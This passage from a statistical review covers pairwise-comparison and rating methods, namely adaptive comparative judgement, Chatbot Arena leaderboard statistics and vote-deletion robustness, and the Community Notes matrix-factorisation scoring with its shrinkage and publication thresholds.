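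Up to constant and logarithmic factors, an item needs 1/g² comparisons, where g is the gap between its win rate and that of the nearest item on the other side of the boundary. Suppose 100 items have evenly spaced win rates, with a gap of Δ between neighbours. Finding the top ten then takes about 3.2/Δ² comparisons in total if each item receives only as many as it needs, and 100/Δ² if every item receives the same number. For a complete ranking, the formula gives 100/Δ² either way, because every item is Δ from its nearest neighbour.

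This algorithm assumes nothing about how the win probabilities of different pairs are related. Heckel and colleagues prove that using an algorithm designed for data that follow a Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no win probability is close to 0 or 1. Items with nearly equal win rates are the hardest to separate, and knowing the model's formula does not make this much easier. They also show that a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce any achievable set of overall win rates, so the restriction to such models does not exclude the hard cases.

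The result is consistent with the large saving, described earlier, from fitting a Bradley-Terry model instead of testing each pair separately. An overall win rate also pools an item's results against all its opponents, so it achieves most of that saving without the model.

When outcomes are nearly certain, the theorem no longer applies and a model can help a great deal. Sorting then finds the best item with on the order of N log N comparisons, while Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs N² log N. The theorem also doesn't cover the d log N result for items with known positions, because that result relies on extra knowledge about the items and error-free answers.

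Algorithms that rely on a model can become less accurate if the model is wrong. In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the win probabilities in a Bradley-Terry model with random numbers. As the share of random numbers grew, two algorithms designed for more structured data failed much more often to find the best item, while the model-free algorithm kept finding it.

### High reliability from random answers

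The main objection to adaptive selection is that it can make a poor ranking look reliable. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reported simulations in which adaptive pairing gave a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 even when the answers were random. Random answers reflect no real differences between items, so the true reliability is zero.

If eight equally good essays get three comparisons each and a coin toss decides every result, a Swiss tournament always ends with one essay with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. Random pairing gives the same records on average, but the opponents differ. In the Swiss tournament, the unbeaten essay has beaten others that were also winning, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it an especially high score. The essay with no wins gets an especially low score because it lost to others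 that were also losing.

The fitted scores, after the usual adjustment of up to 0.3 of a win, have a standard deviation of about 1.9 in one such Swiss tournament and 1.3 in a random schedule with the same win records. More rounds of pairing items with similar scores can increase the spread further. The standard errors used in SSR are not adjusted for the use of earlier results to choose pairs, and SSR rises if the spread grows faster than these errors.

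Hamilton and Tawn show that the Bradley-Terry estimate for a given set of labels is the same whether the pairs were chosen randomly or adaptively. The bias arises because adaptive selection makes labels that produce extreme scores more likely. When two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and a single win over a strong essay raises the winner's score sharply. Enough repeat comparisons would correct the error, but most studies cannot collect that many.

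### The test on real essays

Critics argued that the simulations did not represent real judging. In response, *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) compared adaptive and random pairing on real English essays from the GCSE, an exam taken in England at about 16. Hamilton and Tawn report that 18 examiners judged 150 essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with an average of 14.4 comparisons per essay, while 16 other examiners judged the same essays in random pairs, with an average of 13.3.

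The first group also judged nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays. Earlier results could not influence the pairing in this all-play-all set, so it showed how much adaptive pairing had exaggerated the spread of scores. The SSR was 0.97 in the adaptive session but 0.82 in the all-play-all comparisons, so error accounted for about 18% of the variation in scores, not 3%. Random pairing gave an SSR of 0.70. The final analysis revised the all-play-all figure to 0.84 and the random-pairing figure to 0.72.

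Even after this correction, the adaptive session was more reliable, and its additional comparisons explain only about 0.02 of the difference. Some of the gain from adaptive pairing may therefore have been real, although the two groups of examiners could also have differed in consistency. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for another by the same student, so the adaptive ranking was no more accurate by that measure.

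### Less adaptive pairing

The software's makers accepted the criticism and made the pairing less adaptive, as Kimbell (2021) describes in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*. Kimbell had worked on the project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that produced the original software, so this is partly an insider's account.

The original algorithm was designed to choose pairs 0.67 points apart, so that the better item had odds of about two to one of winning. In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated sessions with 100 items and different gaps. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 points, with at least 15 rounds of judging for a gap of 1.5 and at least 12 for a gap of 2.5. Each item appears about once per round. Bramley told Kimbell that he considered a gap of 1.5 sensible, and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the bias.

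He also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using. A comparison at the original gap provides 90% of the maximum information, but this falls to 60% at 1.5 points and 28% at 2.5. Random pairs average about 50% for items with a standard deviation of 1.9, the value Bramley thought realistic. The smaller recommended gap is therefore only slightly more informative than random pairing, and the larger one is less informative. Kimbell argues that users should adjust the degree of adaptivity instead of abandoning it, but these figures suggest that few settings would both limit inflation and provide much more information than random pairing.

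RM Education later acquired the algorithm and adopted the recommendations in its product. RM Compare acknowledges the inflation was real, but still suggests planning around ten comparisons per item and adding more only if SSR is still below 0.8. Ten is below the recommended minimum of 12 to 15 rounds. Stopping as soon as SSR passes a threshold also biases the final SSR upward, because judging is more likely to end when SSR happens to be too high.

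### Better estimation

Hamilton and Tawn prefer to keep adaptive pairing and correct the scores. The usual adjustment shrinks an item's score according to its share of wins. With adaptive pairing, both strong and weak items win about half their comparisons, so the adjustment has little effect on the items that need it most. Their alternative, the α-adjustment, depends on an item's predicted chance of beating all the others. It is equivalent to giving each item a small fraction of an imaginary win against every other item, with these fractions adding to α.

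They tested both adjustments on the GCSE data. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated scores, which should be about the same for all three sets of labels.

| Estimation method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All labels combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Usual adjustment, 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
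| α-adjustment, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The α-adjustment removes most of the stretching, but the best value of α depends on how adaptive the pairing was. Setting α to 0.5 works well for the adaptive pairs but seems to shrink the scores from random pairs too much.

Hamilton and Tawn's second method uses a bootstrap to measure the bias directly. It simulates new sessions from the estimated scores, using the same pairing rule, and calculates how much the new estimates exaggerate those scores on average. It then subtracts this average from the original estimates. In simulations of 100 items with 20 comparisons each, this brought the bias close to zero for Swiss tournaments. The method requires the exact pairing algorithm, which Hamilton and Tawn did not have for the GCSE study. It also assumes that all raters share one set of Bradley-Terry scores, so it cannot correct for lasting differences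 in taste between raters.

### An independent check

Because SSR can be too high in adaptive data, a study needs evidence from labels that were not used to choose the pairs. Splitting the raters of one adaptive session in half does not provide such labels, because the pairs each half judged depended on the other half's answers.

A stronger check is to run two separate sessions with different raters and correlate the scores. Digital Assess, which then owned the software, did this with essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. According to Kimbell, SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. If random error were the only problem, the correlation would have been about 0.95. Some of the gap may reflect lasting disagreement between the two groups of raters, which SSR can miss even when pairs are chosen at random. The gap was smaller in two studies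 of mathematics work that used the same algorithm, where SSR was around 0.9 and the rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87.

Comparing a new ranking with existing marks is a weaker check of its accuracy. *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026) used RM Compare to reassess 107 law exam papers, with about 15 comparisons per paper. SSR was 0.85 to 0.89. Over 90% of the resulting grades were within one grade of the original, but fewer than half matched exactly. Several examiners had divided up the original grading, usually with one examiner per paper, and course coordinators chose the grade boundaries for the new ranking, so the mismatch does not show which ranking was more accurate.

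An all-play-all test on a subset of the items costs less than repeating the whole session. For example, a researcher could take 20 items from across the adaptive scale and ask ten new raters to judge 19 pairs each, which covers all 190 pairs once. The researcher can then check how well the adaptive scores predict the new choices. If two items are two points apart on the adaptive scale, raters should choose the higher one 88% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the real difference is about 0.4 points and the adaptive scale is roughly five times too wide. About 40 pairs with this predicted gap would be enough to tell 60% from 88%.

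## Evidence from public chatbot leaderboards

Public leaderboards collect far more labels than the studies described so far, but most visitors vote only a few times. The best known is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By 2025, visitors had cast more than three million votes on over 400 models, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

### From votes to a rank spread

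Arena visitors write their own prompts and compare two anonymous answers. They can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the platform fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. Each vote is first weighted in inverse proportion to how often the site shows that pair of models, so that frequently shown pairs don't dominate the scores. The weighting doesn't correct for who chooses to vote. On the published scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote against the lower-scored model.

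A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates how likely each pair of chatbots is to tie, which fits the observed ties much better. LMArena also fits a version of the model that adjusts for answer style, such as length and formatting.

Arena now reports a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position when all models are sorted by score. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Here is an example with three models.

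| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,490–1,510 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,485 | 1,473–1,497 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,470 | 1,460–1,480 | 3 | 2–3 |

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By this rule A and C are tied, although A's whole interval lies above C's. Intervals are therefore a better guide than rank spreads for choosing between two particular models.

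The spread also depends on every interval containing the model's true score. If each of 100 models has a separate 95% interval, about five will miss. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) construct sets of possible ranks that, in large samples, contain every model's true rank at once with a chosen probability.

Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and usually has more. If 1,000 votes are all decisive and the opponents are evenly matched with known scores, the 95% interval extends about 22 points either side of the score, which is too wide to separate models with similar scores. A model with a ten-point lead wins 51.4% of direct comparisons, and by the formula given earlier, it takes about 4,600 of them for the 95% interval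 around its win rate to exclude 50%.

### Many voters with few votes each

The number of votes has grown greatly, but the number per voter has barely changed. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2024) gives totals for the first three months, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a log that runs to August 2024. *3D Arena* (2025) reports much more activity per voter on a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects.

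| Leaderboard and period | Votes | Voters | Mean votes per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, first three months | 53,000 | 19,000 | 2.8 |
| Arena, to January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 |
| Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | 1,795,852 | 491,867 | 3.7 |
| 3D Arena, to May 2025 | 123,243 | 8,096 | 15.2 |

Arena counts voters by internet address, so people sharing an office may appear as one voter and a traveller as several. A few voters also cast far more votes than the mean. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on pairs of unchanging models. That is about 70 votes each, compared with an average of 2.5 for everyone else. Liu and colleagues needed voters with at least 50 votes and found only 42 in a dataset from about 13,000 addresses.

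The variance formula favours this broad, shallow design for estimating a population's average choice. The most active voters weaken the advantage somewhat. Someone who votes 70 times will seldom see the same pair twice, but a general taste for long answers could influence all 70 votes.

The same data are nearly useless for learning individual voters' rankings, because most Arena voters give fewer labels than the embedding models described earlier typically needed. Researchers also often cannot tell which labels came from the same voter. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its Arena data do not identify voters, although one person may have voted several times.

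A release of 140,000 votes from 2025 identifies sessions, meaning continuous conversations that are probably with one person. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that later votes differ from first votes because, after each vote, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. Including these later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Collecting more votes per session therefore also changes what the leaderboard measures.

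### Deleting the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, ask whether deleting a tiny share of the votes, chosen to do the most damage, can change the model in first place. They can't test every possible set of votes, because even 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs. Their method instead looks for promising votes and then checks them:

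1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and find the leader's closest rival.
2. Estimate how much deleting each vote would change the gap between the two. This is a first-order approximation. It treats the vote's weight as a number that can fall gradually from 1 to 0, and assumes that the gap keeps changing at its initial rate.
3. Select the votes whose deletion would help the rival most, adding up their separate effects.
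4. Delete those votes, refit the model exactly and see whether the order has changed.

If the method finds no change, it tries the next-closest rival. The exact refit rules out false alarms, but the search can miss a set of votes that would change the ranking if their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Failing to find such a set therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

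Deleting two of the 57,477 votes in a released Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model ranked first. The 0.003% in the paper's abstract refers to these two votes, and so to a historical dataset, not the live leaderboard. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the paper is inconsistent about which originally ranked first. In both deleted votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, and removing those losses moved it to first place.

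Upsets like these influence scores the most. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it. One of the two voters had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it favoured the GPT-4 answer each time. The voters may have made mistakes or had unusual tastes.

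The table shows the results for several sets of human votes. For the fourth column, Huang and colleagues ranked models by their confidence intervals, so that several could share first place, and checked whether the group of models in first place changed. For the last column, they deleted a random 1% of the votes 100 times.

| Dataset | Votes | Deletions that change the leader | Deletions that change the leading group | Random trials that keep the leader |
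|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) | 77% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) | 100% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) | 100% |

MT-bench was by far the most robust, although it had the fewest votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, most of them graduate students, whereas visitors to the other sites write their own prompts. The annotators are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing the leader still required deleting 1.67% of the judgements when a language model judged MT-bench answers instead. MT-bench also compares only six models, so a much larger share of its votes involves the top two. The experiments don't separate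 these effects from the effect of question quality.

### What each kind of deletion measures

Random deletion removes votes for and against a model in roughly equal numbers, so most of their effects cancel out. Worst-case deletion removes only votes that shift the ranking in the same direction, so their effects add up. To see how each test relates to the amount of data, suppose one model wins 51% of the votes in a contest between two.

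| Votes | Result | Lead in standard errors | Worst-case deletions that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 510 to 490 | 0.6 | 21 (2.1%) |
| 10,000 | 5,100 to 4,900 | 2.0 | 201 (2.0%) |
| 100,000 | 51,000 to 49,000 | 6.3 | 2,001 (2.0%) |

The smallest sample is weak evidence that the first model is better and the largest is overwhelming evidence, yet deleting about 2% of the votes reverses the result in either case. The percentage needed depends on how close the contest is and hardly at all on how many people voted. A leaderboard can therefore be fragile in the worst case even when it has enough votes. This fragility means that the conclusion would change if a few votes were mistaken or fraudulent, which is a real concern for a public website. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few hundred fake votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

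Deleting 1% of the votes at random can't reverse any of the results in the table, not even the one from 1,000 votes, so passing this test doesn't prove that a sample is large enough. The test is more informative when the leader sometimes changes. If votes are independent, deleting 1% of them typically shifts an estimated gap by about a tenth of its standard error. The Chatbot Arena leader stayed first after 77% of such deletions, which implies a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors. A new sample of the same size would reverse the top two nearly half the time.

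The two GPT-4 models were thus practically tied, which explains why deleting two votes could change which one ranked first. Huang and colleagues confirmed that the gap mattered by removing every vote that involved the second-placed model. Changing the leader then required deleting 38 votes. When they removed all votes involving the models in second to fifth place, it required deleting 63. That is still only about 0.1% of the original votes, so the small gaps between the top models explain much of the ranking's sensitivity to a few votes, but perhaps not all of it.

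Readers can identify near-ties from confidence intervals, and the rank spread makes them easier to see. Even so, 29 deletions changed Chatbot Arena's leading group. When overlapping intervals define a group, a small change can move a model near the cutoff into or out of it.

### Four ranking algorithms on the same votes

Rankings can also differ because of the algorithm. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by tracking each rating's uncertainty, which shrinks as the model plays more matches. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen match, and the models visited most often rank highest.

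The researchers used two datasets. The first had nearly 245,000 Chatbot Arena match-ups among 57 models. Some models had over 30,000 match-ups and others fewer than 1,000. The second, SLAM, had 2,858 match-ups among 11 models, and each model had between 501 and 529.

In their first test, Daynauth and colleagues took groups of three models in which the first won most of its matches against the second, and the second won most of its matches against the third. They measured how often the final ranking kept that order. In the second test, they fitted each algorithm to 75% of the matches, predicted the rest, and scored the predictions by F1.

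| Algorithm | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

With balanced match-ups, all four algorithms predicted SLAM results about equally well, and their rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.89 with one another. With Arena's uneven match-ups, the correlations fell as low as 0.74. The Markov chain method did especially badly on models with sparse match-ups.

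Bradley-Terry kept the most three-model orders in both datasets, but Elo had the highest F1 on Arena. Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to Bradley-Terry overestimating models with very lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. However, the F1 scores are hard to interpret as measures of how well each method predicts single votes. Elo's reported F1 for GPT-4 Turbo is 0.95, but always predicting a win for that model would give only about 0.86 on this record, and a fixed ranking could hardly do better.

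The first test also has a weakness. SLAM has only about 52 matches per pair, so many of the majorities that it treats as correct could be due to chance. A ranking that disagrees with them may be more accurate than one that agrees.

Elo also varied most when the researchers changed its settings, particularly on the smaller dataset. A full Bradley-Terry fit avoids Elo's instability, as explained earlier. But *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) notes that even a full fit settles on true values only if such values exist.

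### Voters who want different things

A single set of true values may not exist if voters want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary populations and six models, A to F. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. The second has ten equally large groups with varied tastes, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C, and everyone ranks F fourth.

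For each pair of models, 60% of people in both populations prefer the alphabetically earlier one. A leaderboard based only on the result for each pair will therefore rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F for both populations. If visitors try the top three, everyone from the second population will find a favourite, but 40% of those from the first will find only the three models they like least. Collecting one vote each from millions more people would not show which population the leaderboard serves.

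A second vote from the same people would distinguish the two populations. In each population, 40% prefer F to A. If the site then asks that 40% to compare B with E, all of them choose E in the first population and B in the second. As with average scores in Aiyer and Shao's work, extra voters cannot replace extra labels per voter here.

Haghtalab and colleagues want a leaderboard to be locally stable, meaning that, for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to all of the top k. In the first population, the usual top three of A, B and C fails this test because 40% of users, more than one-third, prefer F to all three. Replacing C with F fixes this, because the top three then includes each user's favourite.

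The algorithm builds a list of k models in rounds, each time adding models that suit the users poorly served by earlier choices. It chooses which pairs to show each user, and the number of comparisons it needs per user grows roughly in proportion to k. The theoretical guarantee is weak because it limits the share of users who prefer an excluded model only to about 16/k, which is over 100% for a top ten.

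The algorithm did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and the 20 largest prompt categories from Arena's 140,000-vote release. They treated the Bradley-Terry ranking for each category as the typical ranking of one group, then simulated users whose rankings varied around it. Their methods produced locally stable rankings in every test. The ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking was not locally stable for the top four and top five when users stayed close to their group's ranking. When users varied more, it was unstable only for the top five, and when they varied most, it was locally stable.

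The result shows that a pooled ranking can neglect a large group, but the groups here are kinds of task rather than kinds of people. Someone who writes both code and poetry would belong to two. So far, too few voters have made enough comparisons to determine how often real users are left without a good option.

### The case for one ranking

Even the pluralistic method produces a single ranking, designed to include something for every large group. An ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking instead helps identify the model that people prefer most often on average. A company that must choose one default chatbot for all its customers may reasonably want that model, and collecting a few votes from each of many voters is a good way to find it. In Haghtalab and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary ranking was also stable at most cut-offs.

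Pooling votes from different months is reasonable too, at least for 2024. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that did not change and found that voters became harder to please, with the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rising by 1.9 percentage points a month from January to August. But when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.9 to 1.9 points. Pooling is less clearly reasonable for 2023, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models.

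Ranking models separately for each task leaves fewer votes per ranking. In LMArena's 2025 data, about 7% of new prompts were about mathematics and 26% about coding. If votes were divided in those proportions, confidence intervals would be nearly four times as wide for a mathematics ranking as for the overall one, and about twice as wide for a coding ranking. A separate ranking therefore helps only if models' relative strengths on that task differ from their overall relative strengths by more than the added error.

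## Evidence from Community Notes

On the platform X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X then uses a latent-embedding model to determine which notes everyone sees. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a June 2025 data release in which 1.15 million people had given 133 million ratings to 1.87 million notes. That is about 115 labels per rater, whereas Arena's voters averaged fewer than four.

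Each Community Notes label is a rating of a single note, so the model has to estimate how generous each rater is in general. Pairwise choices don't require this estimate, because a rater's generosity applies to both items and cancels out.

### From ratings to one score

The model codes the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the programme's original name, give this formula for the rating of note j by rater h:

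predicted rating = μ + a_h + b_j + f_h × g_j

Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, a_h is the rater's leniency and b_j is the note's intercept. The factors f_h and g_j are single numbers that represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they conflict.

Suppose μ is 0.17, as in Truong and colleagues' fit to the real data, and a note has a factor of 0.4. Two raters of average leniency, with factors of 0.5 and −0.5, both rate it helpful. Without the note's intercept, the formula predicts 0.37 for the first rater and −0.03 for the second. The residuals, or unexplained parts of the ratings, are 0.63 and 1.03. The note's intercept comes from the average of such residuals, so it rises more with support from the second rater, whose factor has the opposite sign from the note's.

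A note's score is its intercept, which is high when raters on both sides like the note. A note that only one side likes gets a large factor and a modest intercept. Under the main model, X publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

Community Notes uses the product of a rater's factor and a note's factor only to correct for who rated the note, before giving the note one score for everyone. Recommender systems and reward models with rater embeddings use the same kind of product to predict what one person will like. In Community Notes, a rater's factor therefore has to be accurate enough to improve the average, but it doesn't have to predict that person's choices well.

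Wojcik and colleagues tested the result on Twitter users who were not contributors. Those who saw a note chosen by a model of this type were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than those who saw no note. Notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful reduced agreement by 22%. The 41% figure is probably too high, because the researchers used that survey to choose among algorithms. A later survey with different notes found a reduction of 26%.

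### Shrinkage and the number of ratings

Like other matrix factorisations, the fit penalises large parameters. It penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, because Wojcik and colleagues considered publishing a poor note worse than missing a good one.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that this penalty works like 8.97 imaginary ratings with a residual of zero. If K people have rated a note, then

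intercept = mean residual × K / (K + 8.97).

A note reaches 0.40 only if its mean residual is above 0.40 and K is at least 3.588 / (mean residual − 0.40).

| Mean residual | Intercept after 5 ratings | After 20 | After 100 | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 72 |

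Whether a note meets the threshold therefore depends on how many ratings it has as well as how favorable they are. An additional helpful rating can even push a note that barely qualifies below the threshold. With 18 ratings and a mean residual of 0.60, a note has an intercept of just over 0.400. If a lenient, like-minded rater then calls it helpful and leaves a residual of only 0.30, the intercept falls to 0.397 and the note no longer qualifies.

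Laprevotte refitted the model and found 529,847 notes that still had the status "needs more ratings" but passed every check except the intercept threshold. Of these, 178,783 (33.7%) had a mean residual high enough for the intercept to eventually reach the 0.40 threshold if they kept receiving ratings of the same quality. Many never will, because qualified raters stop rating them early. Among the 152,749 of these that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

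Some of these notes probably have high averages by luck. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) fitted the standard model to 45 million ratings and found a typical error of about 0.29 when predicting ratings it had not seen. If ratings scatter by that much, a note with a true mean residual of 0.30 will average more than 0.40 about 20% of the time with six ratings, but only about 3% of the time with 30. Shrinkage prevents such mistakes by requiring six ratings to average almost 1.00, but as a result X also withholds some good notes.

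### Raters with few labels

The original model excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had given fewer than ten. Wojcik and colleagues describe how these exclusions changed the data from the programme's first 45 weeks.

| | Before the minimums | After |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 15,368 | 7,088 |
| Raters | 7,544 | 3,261 |
| Ratings | 160,677 | 124,241 |
| Median ratings per note | 4 | 10 |
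| Median ratings per rater | 8 | 22 |

The minimums excluded 57% of the raters but only 23% of the ratings. A second filter, based mainly on how often a rater's early ratings matched the notes' provisional status, removed about half of the remaining raters and ratings.

A minimum of ten ratings per rater is still common. Community Notes' documentation page *contributor scores* explains that the system needs this many to assess how closely a new rater's judgements of notes match other people's. Meta's *Community Notes* page sets the same minimum for its own version of the programme. One label from each of a thousand people, the best design for estimating a simple average, would therefore contribute nothing, because the model needs information about each rater before it can correct for their viewpoint.

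Ten ratings still give little information about a rater. Shrinkage pulls a new rater's factor towards zero, which the model treats as a neutral viewpoint rather than an unknown one. In the earlier example, the like-minded rater's support left a residual of 0.63. If that rater were new, with an estimated factor of zero, the same rating would leave a residual of 0.83, and the note would get credit for appealing to someone neutral. Goyal and colleagues point out that this default keeps the estimates stable but also gives influence to people whose leanings the model has not yet detected.

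They also measured how many ratings it takes to learn what they call a person's quality sensitivity, which is how closely the person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after removing the effects of leniency and viewpoint. They split each rater's labels in half at random, estimated the trait from each half and correlated the results. The last column shows the correlations after the Spearman-Brown correction.

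| Ratings per rater | Raters | Split-half correlation | Corrected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–50 | 137,551 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 50–100 | 76,434 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100–200 | 49,024 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 200–500 | 32,387 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 500 or more | 14,935 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

By this measure, reliably estimating a single number for a real person takes well over 100 of their labels. The table is only a rough guide to other traits, because viewpoint may be easier to learn and the most active raters may be more consistent to begin with. Even so, the real raters needed to provide far more labels than the 10 to 30 that were enough to predict many of the simulated raters' choices in the reward-model experiments.

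### How quickly a note's score settles

Goyal and colleagues also tested how the number of raters affects a note's score. They took notes from October 2024 that eventually received at least 200 ratings, kept the rater parameters fixed, and estimated each note's quality from a few of its ratings. They then compared these estimates with the model's estimates from a few days later. Their error measure converts directly into a correlation.

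| Ratings used | Correlation with later score, random ratings | Correlation with later score, earliest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 160 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

A note's earliest ratings are less informative than a random sample of the same size. The first 80 ratings predicted the note's later score about as well as 43 ratings chosen at random. The first people to rate a note probably differ from those who rate it later, and the model corrects for only some of the differences. A formula that treats early ratings as a random sample will therefore overstate their precision.

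These correlations measure stability, not accuracy. Like those in the resampling experiments, they are somewhat too high, because the early and later scores share ratings.

Giving more weight to quality-sensitive raters meant that 26–40% fewer ratings were needed for a given level of stability. This comparison is not entirely fair, because Goyal and colleagues judged each model against its own later scores, so they added a simulation with known note quality. In the simulation, weighting reduced the error by about a quarter when 30% of raters ignored quality, but by only 6% when all raters were equally sensitive to it. A new rater's weight starts close to the average and changes as labels accumulate, so the method depends on people who have already rated many notes.

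### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a different way to handle notes that fall short of the threshold. The rule publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that for several notes X has already published. It describes the evidence with eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale:

- the total support from raters on that side, measured relative to each rater's usual generosity
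- the total opposition, measured in the same way
- the number of ratings
- the number of ratings from people far from the centre

One note "dominates" another if it has at least as much support, as many ratings and as many ratings from the far ends on both sides, and no more opposition on either. The rule publishes a note when four conditions hold:

1. It dominates at least five previously published notes.
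2. No note that X previously rated "not helpful" dominates it.
3. Its total support is at least 3.0, the equivalent of about eight typical ratings.
4. The first three conditions would still hold after one more rating with the maximum opposition, from either side.

The rule adds up support instead of averaging it, so another supportive rating can never disqualify a note. Laprevotte used notes written before 10 November 2025 as precedents and replayed the ratings of 857,256 later notes in chronological order.

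| | Notes | Share of random readers' ratings that were helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Published by both X and the rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Published by X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Published by the rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The last column uses ratings from people to whom X showed the notes at random. Laprevotte had kept these ratings out of the rule's calculations. Using the rule alongside X's system would have increased the number of published notes by 39%. Of the notes that both published, the rule published 68.7% first, with a median lead of 0.9 hours.

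Weakening X's shrinkage did worse than the rule. Laprevotte reduced the penalty in a reconstruction of the main model until it added about as many notes as the rule did. The notes that only the weaker penalty added scored 10.6 points lower than those that only the rule added. When the reconstruction used a lower threshold instead of a weaker penalty, the gap was 3.4 points. The number of ratings alone is therefore a poor guide to which waiting notes are ready, and knowing which side the support came from helps.

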